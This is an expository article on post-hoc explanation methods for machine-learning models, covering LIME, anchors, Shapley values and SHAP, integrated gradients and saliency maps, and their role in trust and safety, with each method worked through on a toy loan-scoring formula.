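# Post-hoc explanations of supervised learning models and their role in trust and safety

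## What is a post-hoc explanation, and why do people want one?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of how a machine-learning model behaves, produced after training and without changing the model ("post hoc" is Latin for "after this"). For example, a bank may tell an applicant that low savings counted against her, or a hospital program may colour the patches of a scan that most raised its estimate of the chance of cancer. In both cases, a second procedure produces the explanation by running on the finished model. Research on such procedures is called explainable AI, or XAI. Much of the interest in it exists because lenders, doctors and courts already act on the output of models whose workings nobody can follow.

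Most of the models in question are supervised, meaning that they learn from inputs paired with correct outputs, such as old loan applications with a record of who repaid, in order to predict the outputs for new inputs. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the loss over the training examples is low. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct outputs. The trained model returns a score for each new input, which may be a probability or a number on some other scale, and the user turns that score into a decision, usually with a cut-off.

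Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the usual measures of a supervised model require only its predictions and the correct answers, so a demand for explanation suggests that people care about something those measures leave out. In his example, an employer wants a hiring model that picks productive people and is also ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to express ethics and legality in a loss function.

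A black box is a model that turns an input into a score in a way people cannot follow. Sometimes the owner keeps the model's workings secret, but more often people can inspect all of them and still not understand how the model reaches its score. A neural network, for example, passes its input through many layers of multiplication by learned weights, with simple non-linear functions in between. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*.

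### A loan model small enough to check

It is hard to judge an explanation of a real black box, because nobody knows what the right explanation would be. A toy model helps. Suppose a lender scores each applicant by

*f* = *I* + *S* + *I*²*S*

where *I* is income and *S* is savings. Both are in standard units, meaning standard deviations above the average applicant. The lender approves a loan when the score reaches 10. Many explanation methods also need a baseline, a reference input that stands for a feature being absent. Here the baseline is (0, 0), the average applicant, who scores 0.

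Suppose an applicant has *I* = 2 and *S* = 1. Her score is 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, and the lender refuses her. Income alone contributes 2 points and savings alone contribute 1. The other 4 points come from income and savings jointly, and would disappear if either were zero. The formula doesn't determine how to divide these 4 points between income and savings, so any method that divides up the score needs a rule for doing so.

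### Kinds of explanation

A formula this short is an interpretable-by-design model, one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. Other examples are linear models with few features and short decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions). But Lipton argued that a deep decision tree or a linear model with a great many features can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The line between interpretable models and post-hoc explanation is also blurred. *Methods Overview* notes that multiplying each feature of a linear model by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives the same result as a well-known post-hoc method. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models in the first place, but many modern models have no known interpretable form, and for those a post-hoc explanation is often the only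 kind available.

A post-hoc explanation can be local, covering one prediction such as the applicant's score of 7, or global, describing the model's behaviour over many inputs. A global explanation might show whether the lender's scores depend more on income than on savings across all applicants. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggested that people need local explanations to justify a specific decision and global ones for scientific understanding or to detect bias.

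Methods also differ in the access they need. Some use only the model's outputs. They change the input, collect the new scores and summarise the differences. These methods work on any model, and an outside auditor who can only submit applications and see the scores can use them. Others use the model's internals, such as the weights of a neural network or the activity of its units, so they work only for certain types of model and for people with access to those internals.

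Most methods fall into four families. Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to a prediction, so income and savings would each get a share of the 7. Explanation by training examples identifies the past cases that influenced the prediction, such as earlier borrowers who defaulted. Concept-based explanation uses ideas people already have, such as "striped" for a picture of a zebra, instead of raw inputs such as pixels. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, usually close to the original, for which the model would have decided differently, such as the same applicant with enough extra savings to reach 10.

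Any of these can be wrong about the model. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what drives the model's output. Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model, and the world may work differently. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes this point about scientists who use explanations to learn about nature. They can check that the model's predictions match the outcomes and that the explanation matches the model, and still not know whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. Similarly, a faithful explanation would show the lender that the formula rewards income and savings in combination, but the lender would need repayment records to find out whether people who have both repay more often.

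### What people want from an explanation

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) collected goals for explanations from 34 researchers and practitioners, and enhancing trust tied for first place. "Enhancing trust" covers three aims that can conflict: making people trust a model, helping them judge when to trust it, and showing that it deserves their trust.

People can be persuaded to trust a model whether or not it is good. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) gives the example of a polished interface. A well-funded project may have both a good interface and a good model, so the two often go together, but a user whose trust comes from the interface would go on trusting the model if it got worse. The paper defines trusting a model as believing that it can keep some contract, such as predicting defaults correctly or not discriminating by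 race, and accepting the risk of relying on it. The trust is warranted if the model's real ability to keep the contract causes it. Researchers can test this by measuring people's trust before and after making the model worse or replacing it with a perfect one. If the trust doesn't change, something other than the model's ability was causing it.

Helping people judge when to trust a model is different from increasing their trust, and may even reduce it. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), this, rather than trust itself, is the key objective in research on how people work with automation. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a credit model that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. An explanation reveals that the model does better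 on some groups of applicants than on others. The model is no more accurate than before, but a loan officer now has some idea which scores to accept and rightly distrusts the rest.

Whether a model deserves trust is a fact about the model and depends on the contract. Lipton gives the example of software that forecasts crime so that a police force can decide where to send officers. One might trust its forecasts to be accurate but not trust it to correct for racial bias in the data, or for its own role in sending more and more patrols to the same neighbourhoods. Evidence that a model deserves trust need not involve explanations. A patient may trust a doctor because the doctor's reasoning makes sense or because she has a long history of correct diagnoses, and Jacovi and Miller accept both kinds of evidence for models too. If a test on realistic cases can settle whether the model meets its contract,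 an explanation adds little.

People also want explanations for safety, because tests often cannot settle whether a system is safe. Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanation to incompleteness, a gap between what people want from a system and what they have managed to specify. Nobody can list every situation in which a complicated system might fail, and a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode. They think some systems need no explanation, such as software that sorts mail by postal code, because the problem is well studied and the software has proved itself in use. Where there is a gap, an explanation may reveal a fault before it does harm. A common fault is reliance on a spurious cue, an input pattern that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a sound reason for it. The opening chapter of Molnar's book, *Introduction*, mentions a whale detector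 that relied on artefacts in the audio files instead of the sounds of whales, a fault that did not show up in its test results. An engineer can look for such faults without needing anyone to trust the model, and may welcome evidence that it should not be trusted.

A person affected by a decision may want an explanation so that she can contest it. Lipton argued that an explanation serves this aim only if it offers clear reasoning from claims that can be proved false, and a way to change the decision if they are. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it recorded her savings as 1, which she can check. If the true figure is 2, her score becomes 2 + 2 + 8 = 12 and she should have the loan. If the lender instead told her that her overall profile was weak, that might describe the model just as accurately, but it would give her nothing to dispute.

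### How the field came about

Explanation was an easier problem when people wrote a program's knowledge by hand. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on infections, used if-then rules drawn up with experts. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter on the project, recounts that its developer Edward Shortliffe first added a command to display the current rule to help with debugging. The team then saw that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Later versions had two commands, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a sample session in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints what it has already established about the organism's stain, shape and use of oxygen. It then prints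 the rule it is trying: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. HOW traces any of the established facts back to the rule or answer it came from.

The physician read a translation of the rule that the program was about to use, so the explanation could hardly misdescribe the mechanism. It could still fall short, and the team found that MYCIN often lacked the medical reasons that made a rule sensible. In the project's survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a clinical advice program. The retrospective lists understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion as overlapping reasons for wanting explanations, so people have wanted them for a mixture of reasons since the field began.

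Models that learn from data have no such rules to print. Around 2010, the standard tools for them ranked features by their usefulness over a whole dataset, which left single predictions unexplained. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed measuring how the predicted probability for a single input changes as each feature increases slightly. The paper tested this on a classifier that separates one species of iris from two others. Petal size mattered for both of the others, but in opposite directions, because one has smaller petals than the target species and the other has larger ones. Averaging over all the flowers can cancel out such differences. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a prediction of any classifier by fitting a simple surrogate model to the classifier's behaviour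 near that input. The paper distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it, and offered a selection of explained predictions to help people decide whether to trust the model.

Funding and research interest grew quickly after that. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year XAI programme with 11 teams to build explainable systems and another to study the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give the programme's goal as enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Users' trust was therefore meant to be warranted, and the programme planned experiments that compared people's performance with and without explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez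 and colleagues (2019), includes a count of publications that shows interest spreading through the research community from 2017.

Some researchers had by then asked what this work was meant to achieve. Lipton complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he asked anyone proposing a post-hoc method to state a clear objective and show evidence of meeting it. He also warned that a method tuned to satisfy its audience could produce plausible but misleading accounts, much as admissions offices have cited "leadership" to justify choices that often disguised discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, and described three ways to test it. In the most convincing test, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. A simpler test gives people a reduced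 task such as forward simulation, in which they see an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. The third involves no people and scores explanations with a formal measure of quality, which is only as good as the evidence that it tracks what people need. Neither Lipton's request nor the call for testing has had much effect. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. It found that 77 percent proposed a new method, 11 percent formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve, and 11 percent included a study with users.

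## How can changing the input show which features mattered?

A direct way to test whether a feature mattered is to remove it and measure how the score changes. Most models can't run with a missing input, so a method called occlusion replaces the feature with its baseline value. The name comes from work on images, where researchers cover one patch of a picture at a time with grey and record how far the score falls. Occlusion needs one extra run of the model per feature and no access to the model's internals.

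In the loan model, resetting the applicant's income to the average lowers her score from 7 to 1, so occlusion gives income 6 points. Resetting her savings instead lowers the score to 2, so savings get 5. These sum to 11, which is 4 more than her score, because occlusion counts the 4 points from the joint term *I*²*S* twice. Occlusion can also count too little. Suppose another lender approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor. An applicant with both would still be approved if she lost either one, so occlusion gives each of them zero, even though she would be rejected if she had neither.

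### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME, the 2016 method of Ribeiro and colleagues, changes many features at once and fits a linear model to the results. It works as follows:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of similar pixels in an image. Each part is either present or absent.
2. Make a few thousand variants of the input by removing parts at random.
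3. Run the model on every variant and record the score.
4. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance from the original: exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance and *σ* sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Pick the *K* parts that best predict the scores, using the lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero. Then fit a weighted linear regression to those parts alone. Its coefficients are the explanation.

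In symbols, the explanation is the surrogate *g* that minimises

Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]² + Ω(*g*)

The sum runs over the variants. *f*(*z*) is the model's score for a variant, *z*′ is the same variant written as a list of present and absent parts, *π*(*z*) is its weight, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty on complexity. In the linear version, the penalty is zero for up to *K* coefficients and infinite beyond that. The five steps find an approximate solution. On a laptop in 2016, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest took under 3 seconds with 5,000 variants. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about 10 minutes.

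Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, an explanation built from parts of the input may not be able to express the model's reason. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to a tint over the whole picture, which no selection of patches can capture. Second, if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will fit it well, though the user can measure and report the misfit.

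Features such as income and savings can't be removed from an input, so versions of LIME for tables of numbers draw nearby values instead. The explanation depends heavily on how near those values are. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) analysed a version that draws samples from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on the input and fits an unweighted regression. They proved that, with enough samples, each coefficient equals the model's average slope over the neighbourhood.

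In the loan model, the slope is 1 + 2*IS* for income and 1 + *I*² for savings. Both equal 5 at the applicant's position, so the coefficients tend to (5, 5) as the neighbourhood shrinks. When the neighbourhood has a standard deviation of 1, they are (5, 6), because the square of an income that varies around 2 averages 5 rather than 4. With a standard deviation of 2, they are (5, 9). Savings may therefore appear to matter as much as income or nearly twice as much, depending on the width the user picks. No width is the correct one, since a narrow neighbourhood describes the effect of small changes and a wide one describes the effect of larger changes. Agarwal and colleagues proved a limit on how much explanations can differ between similar inputs, but that limit gets looser as the neighbourhood shrinks. The coefficients are rates, in points per unit of income or savings, so they need not sum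 to 7.

LIME's standard software for tables changes the input in a less transparent way. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how it divides each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, samples bins at random and draws a number from each. It then records only whether each number fell in the same bin as the original value. Each coefficient therefore applies to a range of a feature's values. In an example from *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the user learns that "feature 3 being between 1.5 and 7.8 is important", rather than that feature 3 is important.

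For linear models, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that these coefficients are proportional to the true slopes. But they also found that changing the width can reduce an important feature's coefficient to zero. If the width is tiny, every variant with any weight shares all its bins with the original, so the regression has no differences to fit. *s-LIME* (2022) shows this on a dataset of wines, where every coefficient was zero at a width of 0.1. The software's default is 0.75, and its makers give no reason for it. Shrinking the neighbourhood, which gives exact slopes in the Gaussian version, therefore gives no explanation in the version that most people run.

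A LIME coefficient doesn't show how far from the input it holds. Anchors, which LIME's inventors proposed in 2018, address this by giving a rule instead. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines an anchor as a rule that the input satisfies, together with the rule's precision, the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same decision. A rule's coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it. For the refused applicant, one anchor is "income between −3 and 2, and savings at most 1". Nobody within those bounds scores above 7, so its precision is 100 percent. If income and savings are independent and follow bell curves, it covers about 82 percent of applicants. But this lender refuses over 99 percent of such a population, so a rule with no conditions would be almost as precise.

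### Shapley values

Occlusion removes one feature and keeps all the others. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* that many methods fit a single formula, a weighted sum of the changes in score when a feature is added to various sets of other features. Occlusion puts all the weight on the set of all other features, while Shapley values spread it over every possible set.

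They come from a 1953 result by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the features. Let *v*(*T*) be the model's score when the features in the set *T* have their real values and the rest sit at the baseline. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*T*|! (*n* − |*T*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [*v*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*T*)]

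where the sum runs over every set *T* that leaves out *i*, and |*T*| is the number of features in *T*. The factorials have a simple meaning. Imagine adding the features one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the change in score when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders. The loan model has only two:

| Order of arrival | Credit to income | Credit to savings |
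|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 2 | 5 |
| Savings, then income | 6 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 3 |

The shares sum to 7. The 4 joint points go to whichever feature arrives last, so each feature gets half of them on average.

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total satisfies four conditions, which Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) set out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The shares must add up to the total, which occlusion's scores fail to do. Two features that add the same amount to every set must get equal shares (symmetry). A feature that adds nothing to any set must get zero (dummy). If one game is the sum of two others, each feature's share in it must be the sum of its shares in those two (additivity).

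Štrumbelj and Kononenko first used Shapley values to explain predictions in 2010, according to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing them. Lundberg and Lee popularized the idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and called their version SHAP. They considered all explanations, including LIME, that give each feature a number and add the numbers up. They proved that only Shapley values have three properties: the numbers sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features (consistency). LIME with its usual weights can violate the first property, consistency, or both.

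The difficulty is cost. A model with 30 features has more than a billion sets of features, and the formula needs the score for each. Lundberg and Lee's solution, KernelSHAP, is a version of LIME with different weights. A set of *k* features out of *n* gets the weight

(*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*)]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one weighs 70 times as much as a set of five. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the coefficients to add up to the score. With these weights, the regression's coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In the loan model, the coefficients must sum to 7 while coming as close as possible to the scores of 2 for income alone and 1 for savings alone. The best compromise overshoots each by 2, giving (4, 3). Using every set would cost as much as before, but a regression on a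 sample of them gives a good estimate with far fewer runs of the model than averaging sampled credits feature by feature.

TreeSHAP avoids sampling for models made of decision trees, which are common in lending. Each leaf of a tree (the end of a chain of questions) gives a fixed output, and whether an input reaches that leaf depends only on the few features tested along the way. Because Shapley values are additive, the algorithm can compute each leaf's contribution separately, then add up the contributions across leaves and trees without listing every possible set of features.

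### What should stand in for a missing feature?

The axioms determine how to divide the score once *v* is fixed, but not how to choose *v*. The shares (4, 3) depend on using one average applicant as the baseline. Many users instead average the score over a population's values for the missing features. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) notes that this is the same as computing Shapley values with each member of the population as the baseline and averaging the results. If income and savings are independent, the same applicant's shares under the same model become 3.5 each. Savings of 1 with income unknown now produce an average score of 2 rather than 1, because the population's squared incomes don't average to zero.

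When features are related, there is a further choice. The interventional value, also called marginal, draws the missing features from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. The conditional value draws them only from people who match the known features:

interventional: *v*(*T*) = E[*f*(*x_T*, *X*_rest)]

conditional: *v*(*T*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X_T* = *x_T*]

Here E is an average over the population, *x_T* stands for the known values, and *X*_rest stands for the missing features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent.

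An extreme case shows how the interventional and conditional values differ. Suppose a model is *f* = *x*₁, and the data contain a second column, *x*₂, that is an exact copy of *x*₁, as when a bank records the same income twice. Both columns average 0, and both equal 1 for the person in question. Under the interventional value, setting *x*₂ to 1 leaves *x*₁ free to vary, so the average score stays at 0 and the shares are (1, 0). Under the conditional value, anyone with *x*₂ = 1 also has *x*₁ = 1, so knowing either column raises the average score to 1 and the shares are (½, ½), which gives half the credit to a column the model doesn't use.

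Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a version of this example to argue that using conditional values is a mistake. They distinguished a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the model. A person's income and savings may influence each other or share a cause, but the entered numbers are the only causes of the model's output, and changing one leaves the others alone. They therefore argued for measuring a number's effect by setting it by hand and letting the others vary as they normally do, which gives the interventional value and requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional values but, because those are hard to compute, approximated them by assuming independent features. Janzing and colleagues considered this approximation the right quantity and thought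 that researchers who tried to bring it closer to the conditional value were making SHAP worse.

Kumar and colleagues thought both choices were bad. Interventional values require the model's output on combinations of feature values that never occur. For example, if a third feature is always the product of two others, drawing it separately produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. The model's output on these inputs may have little to do with what it learned, yet it affects the explanation. A dishonest developer can exploit this to hide discrimination.

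Conditional values need a separate statistical model for every set of features. Estimates from raw data are unreliable when few people match the known values, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found the results highly sensitive to such gaps. Kumar and colleagues also showed that conditional shares depend on which columns are counted as features. In the loan model with independent income and savings, both features start with a share of 3.5. If we add a duplicate savings column that the model ignores, income's share rises to 4, while savings and the duplicate get 1.5 each.

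Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that each choice suits a different purpose. In their first test, they trained a linear model to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is the change that comes from resetting it to the average. The test still shows what interventional values measure, which is probably what a bank needs to know when explaining its own model.

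In their other test, which was about discovery, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to pick only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values spread the credit over the whole group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values did. Interventional values could also benefit from a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so conditional values were partly compensating for the choice of model. Chen and colleagues suggested that conditional values could also reveal when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers left out. In their model of deaths within five years, conditional values gave credit to body mass index although it was not an input.

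This reply seems right about missing features, but it doesn't address Kumar and colleagues' separate objection about additivity. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the product, whatever its value. The loan model's joint term behaves the same way when (0, 0) is the baseline. The applicant's 4 joint points come from an income of 2 and savings of 1, but someone with an income of 1 and savings of 4 would also have 4 joint points, split 2–2 in the same way. Kumar and colleagues add that a positive share doesn't mean that more of the feature would help. In their example, a model scores people by 2 − (*x* − 1)², and a person at *x* = 1 has a Shapley value of 2, but any change to *x* would lower her score. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) goes further, presenting functions for which exact Shapley values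 credit features irrelevant to the prediction and give zero to relevant ones.

Researchers still disagree about which value to use. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, prefers conditional values for finding which features carry information, but calls the choice "not a settled matter" and treats the two as answers to different questions. Descriptions of current practice also conflict. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) finds that interventional values dominate recent work and the most common software, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), published in the same month, calls conditional values standard. TreeSHAP offers an interventional mode, which Gnasso notes is the default in recent releases, and an older mode that estimates conditional values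 from the number of training examples reaching each leaf. Two people can therefore run "SHAP" on the same prediction and get different numbers without either making an error. Sarpong and Commey want papers to state the value function and baseline alongside any attribution, which would at least make such differences visible.

### From one prediction to the whole model

Changing inputs can also show which features matter across a whole dataset. Permutation importance shuffles one column, so that each person receives somebody else's value, and measures how much the model's loss rises. Suppose the loan formula predicts some outcome perfectly, and income and savings are independent and follow bell curves. Shuffling income raises the mean squared error from 0 to 6, and shuffling savings raises it to 12. Savings matter more overall, even though income had the larger Shapley value for the refused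 applicant.

Shuffling has the same weakness as interventional values. When features are related, it creates people who could not exist. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Hooker and Mentch showing that the ranking then depends heavily on how the model extrapolates to these people. SAGE, another global method, applies Shapley's formula to the loss instead of a single score. In Gnasso's conditional version, *v*(*T*) reflects how well the features in *T* alone predict the model's output, and the shares add up to the variance of that output. Under the same assumptions, the loan model's output has a variance of 7, which equals the applicant's score only by coincidence. Savings get 5 of this variance and income gets 2.

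Many scientists use a simpler summary. They average the absolute SHAP values for each feature across many people, so that positive and negative values can't cancel, and discard the features with the smallest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, showed that this can discard a feature that affects the model's output, even with exact interventional values and unlimited data. In their counterexample, the data have two features and all lie on a ring, so many combinations of the two never occur. The model's output on the ring clearly varies with the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. This is possible because the computation also uses the model's outputs off the ring, which they chose so that everything cancels.

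Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values, so that the average covers combinations that the real data lack. They proved that a feature whose SHAP values are zero on all such combinations has no effect on the model there and can safely be removed. They also showed that if a model has *d* features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most *ε*, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below *d*²*ε*. A similar guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, even if KernelSHAP estimates the true Shapley values poorly.

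The guarantee is weak unless the average is very small. With ten features and an average of 0.01, the bound on the squared error is 1, which is uninformative for outputs between 0 and 1. An average of 0.0001 lowers the bound to 0.01, which allows a typical error of up to 0.1. The error is also an average over shuffled rows, so it could be larger on real rows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for discarding features. They offer the shuffle to people who already use SHAP this way, since it takes only a few lines of code and no change to the SHAP software.

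## How can a network's own gradients and concepts explain a prediction?

Changing the input and rerunning the model is slow when the input is a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels. A developer with access to the network can instead compute the gradient, which lists how fast the score rises when each pixel's value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input. Training uses the same procedure to compute how the loss depends on each weight.

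For the loan applicant, with an income of 2 and savings of 1, the gradient of the score is (5, 5). A tenth of a unit more of either would add about half a point to her score. The gradient describes the effect of small changes well, but it doesn't explain how she got a score of 7. A common next step is to multiply each component of the gradient by the feature's value. In a linear model with no constant term, these products add up to the score. Here the products are 10 and 5, which add up to 15 rather than 7, because the loan formula is steeper at her income and savings than it is between zero and those values.

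### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows a network's gradient as an image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) made such maps for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It took the slope of one class's score with respect to each pixel's red, green and blue values, dropped the signs, and used the largest of the three as the pixel's brightness. The signs mean little in photographs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that a dark ball on a bright background would have negative slopes and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, though both are equally good evidence of a ball.

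The bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most, and they often lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues entered a contest for locating objects, using their maps to draw the boxes. Their error rate was 46.4 percent with five guesses per photograph, against 29.9 percent for the winner. Their network had learned only which objects the photographs contained, not where they were. Because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, the researchers had to use colour to extend the bright spots to the rest of it.

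A dark pixel on the map may still be important, because the slope can be near zero even for a feature that matters a great deal, a problem called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU is a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The score climbs from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, although resetting *x* to 0 would lower the score to 0. Similarly, if a zebra's stripes have already pushed the probability of "zebra" close to 1, slightly bolder stripes will barely raise it.

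### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by adding up slopes all the way from a baseline to the input. Imagine moving from the average applicant at (0, 0) to the real one at (2, 1) in a straight line, in many small steps. At each step, the score changes by about the income slope times the change in income, plus the savings slope times the change in savings. The method credits the first part to income and the second to savings. As the steps shrink, the totals become integrals:

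IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* at *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)] d*α*

Here *x* is the input, *x*′ is the baseline, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The steps together make up the whole change in score, so the attributions always sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

In the loan model, income is 2*α* and savings are *α* at each point of the path, so both slopes equal 1 + 4*α*². Their average over the path is 7/3. Income rises by two units, so it gets 14/3, and savings rise by one unit, so they get 7/3. These add up to 7, as they should. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so *x* gets 2 × ½ = 1, the entire score.

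Software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sarpong and Commey note that gradient times input is the one-step version with a baseline of zero, which is why it overshot so badly. With 100 steps, the loan applicant's attributions are about 4.71 and 2.35, which total 7.06. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the attributions' total within 5 percent of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off.

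These attributions differ from the Shapley values of 4 and 3, even though both methods are complete and use the same baseline. The difference comes entirely from the 4 joint points. Shapley values split them equally, while integrated gradients give income two thirds because it appears twice in *I*²*S*. Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, a model that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the whole score to the first input, while Shapley values give each input half. The researchers called preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

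They proved that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two features that have equal values and play identical roles in the model. Shapley values do so too, but they average over many paths, one for each order in which the features can be added. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives other sets of conditions that single out integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey caution that such proofs fix the class of methods in advance, so a user who doesn't accept that class has no reason to accept the conclusion.

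### What the baseline hides

Completeness holds for every baseline, so it doesn't help a user choose one. Suppose the refused applicant wants to know how she differs from someone with the same income but savings of 2, who scores 12 and gets the loan. With that person as the baseline, her attributions are 0 for income and −5 for savings, whereas income was the larger contributor when the baseline was the average applicant. Both explanations are correct, but the comparison with the approved applicant is probably more useful to someone who has been refused.

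For images, the baseline is usually a black picture. The formula multiplies each pixel's average slope by its distance from the baseline, which is zero for a black pixel. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a map that multiplies by pixel values can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises the ball. A white baseline would show the ball but hide the background. The choice of baseline matters on medical scans, for example, where a dark region may be the finding.

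Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. The second condition matters because a picture of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly to score zero for "elephant", and traces of the microscope would then appear in the explanation. Other researchers use a blurred copy of the image as the baseline, or average the attributions over many baselines drawn from the training data. Averaging avoids favouring one colour, but the attributions then add up to the difference between the image's score and the average baseline score, which is harder to picture than the difference from a black image. The path from baseline to image can also cause problems, because a photograph fading in from black passes through dim images unlike any in the training data, and the gradients at those images count as much as the others.

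### SmoothGrad

Raw saliency maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over parts of the picture that seem irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues considered that the network might really depend on those pixels, or that the slopes might fluctuate so sharply that their values at any one point mean little. They gradually changed an image, by too little for a person to see, and tracked the slopes for one pixel. The slopes varied widely, although the network classified every image along the way correctly.

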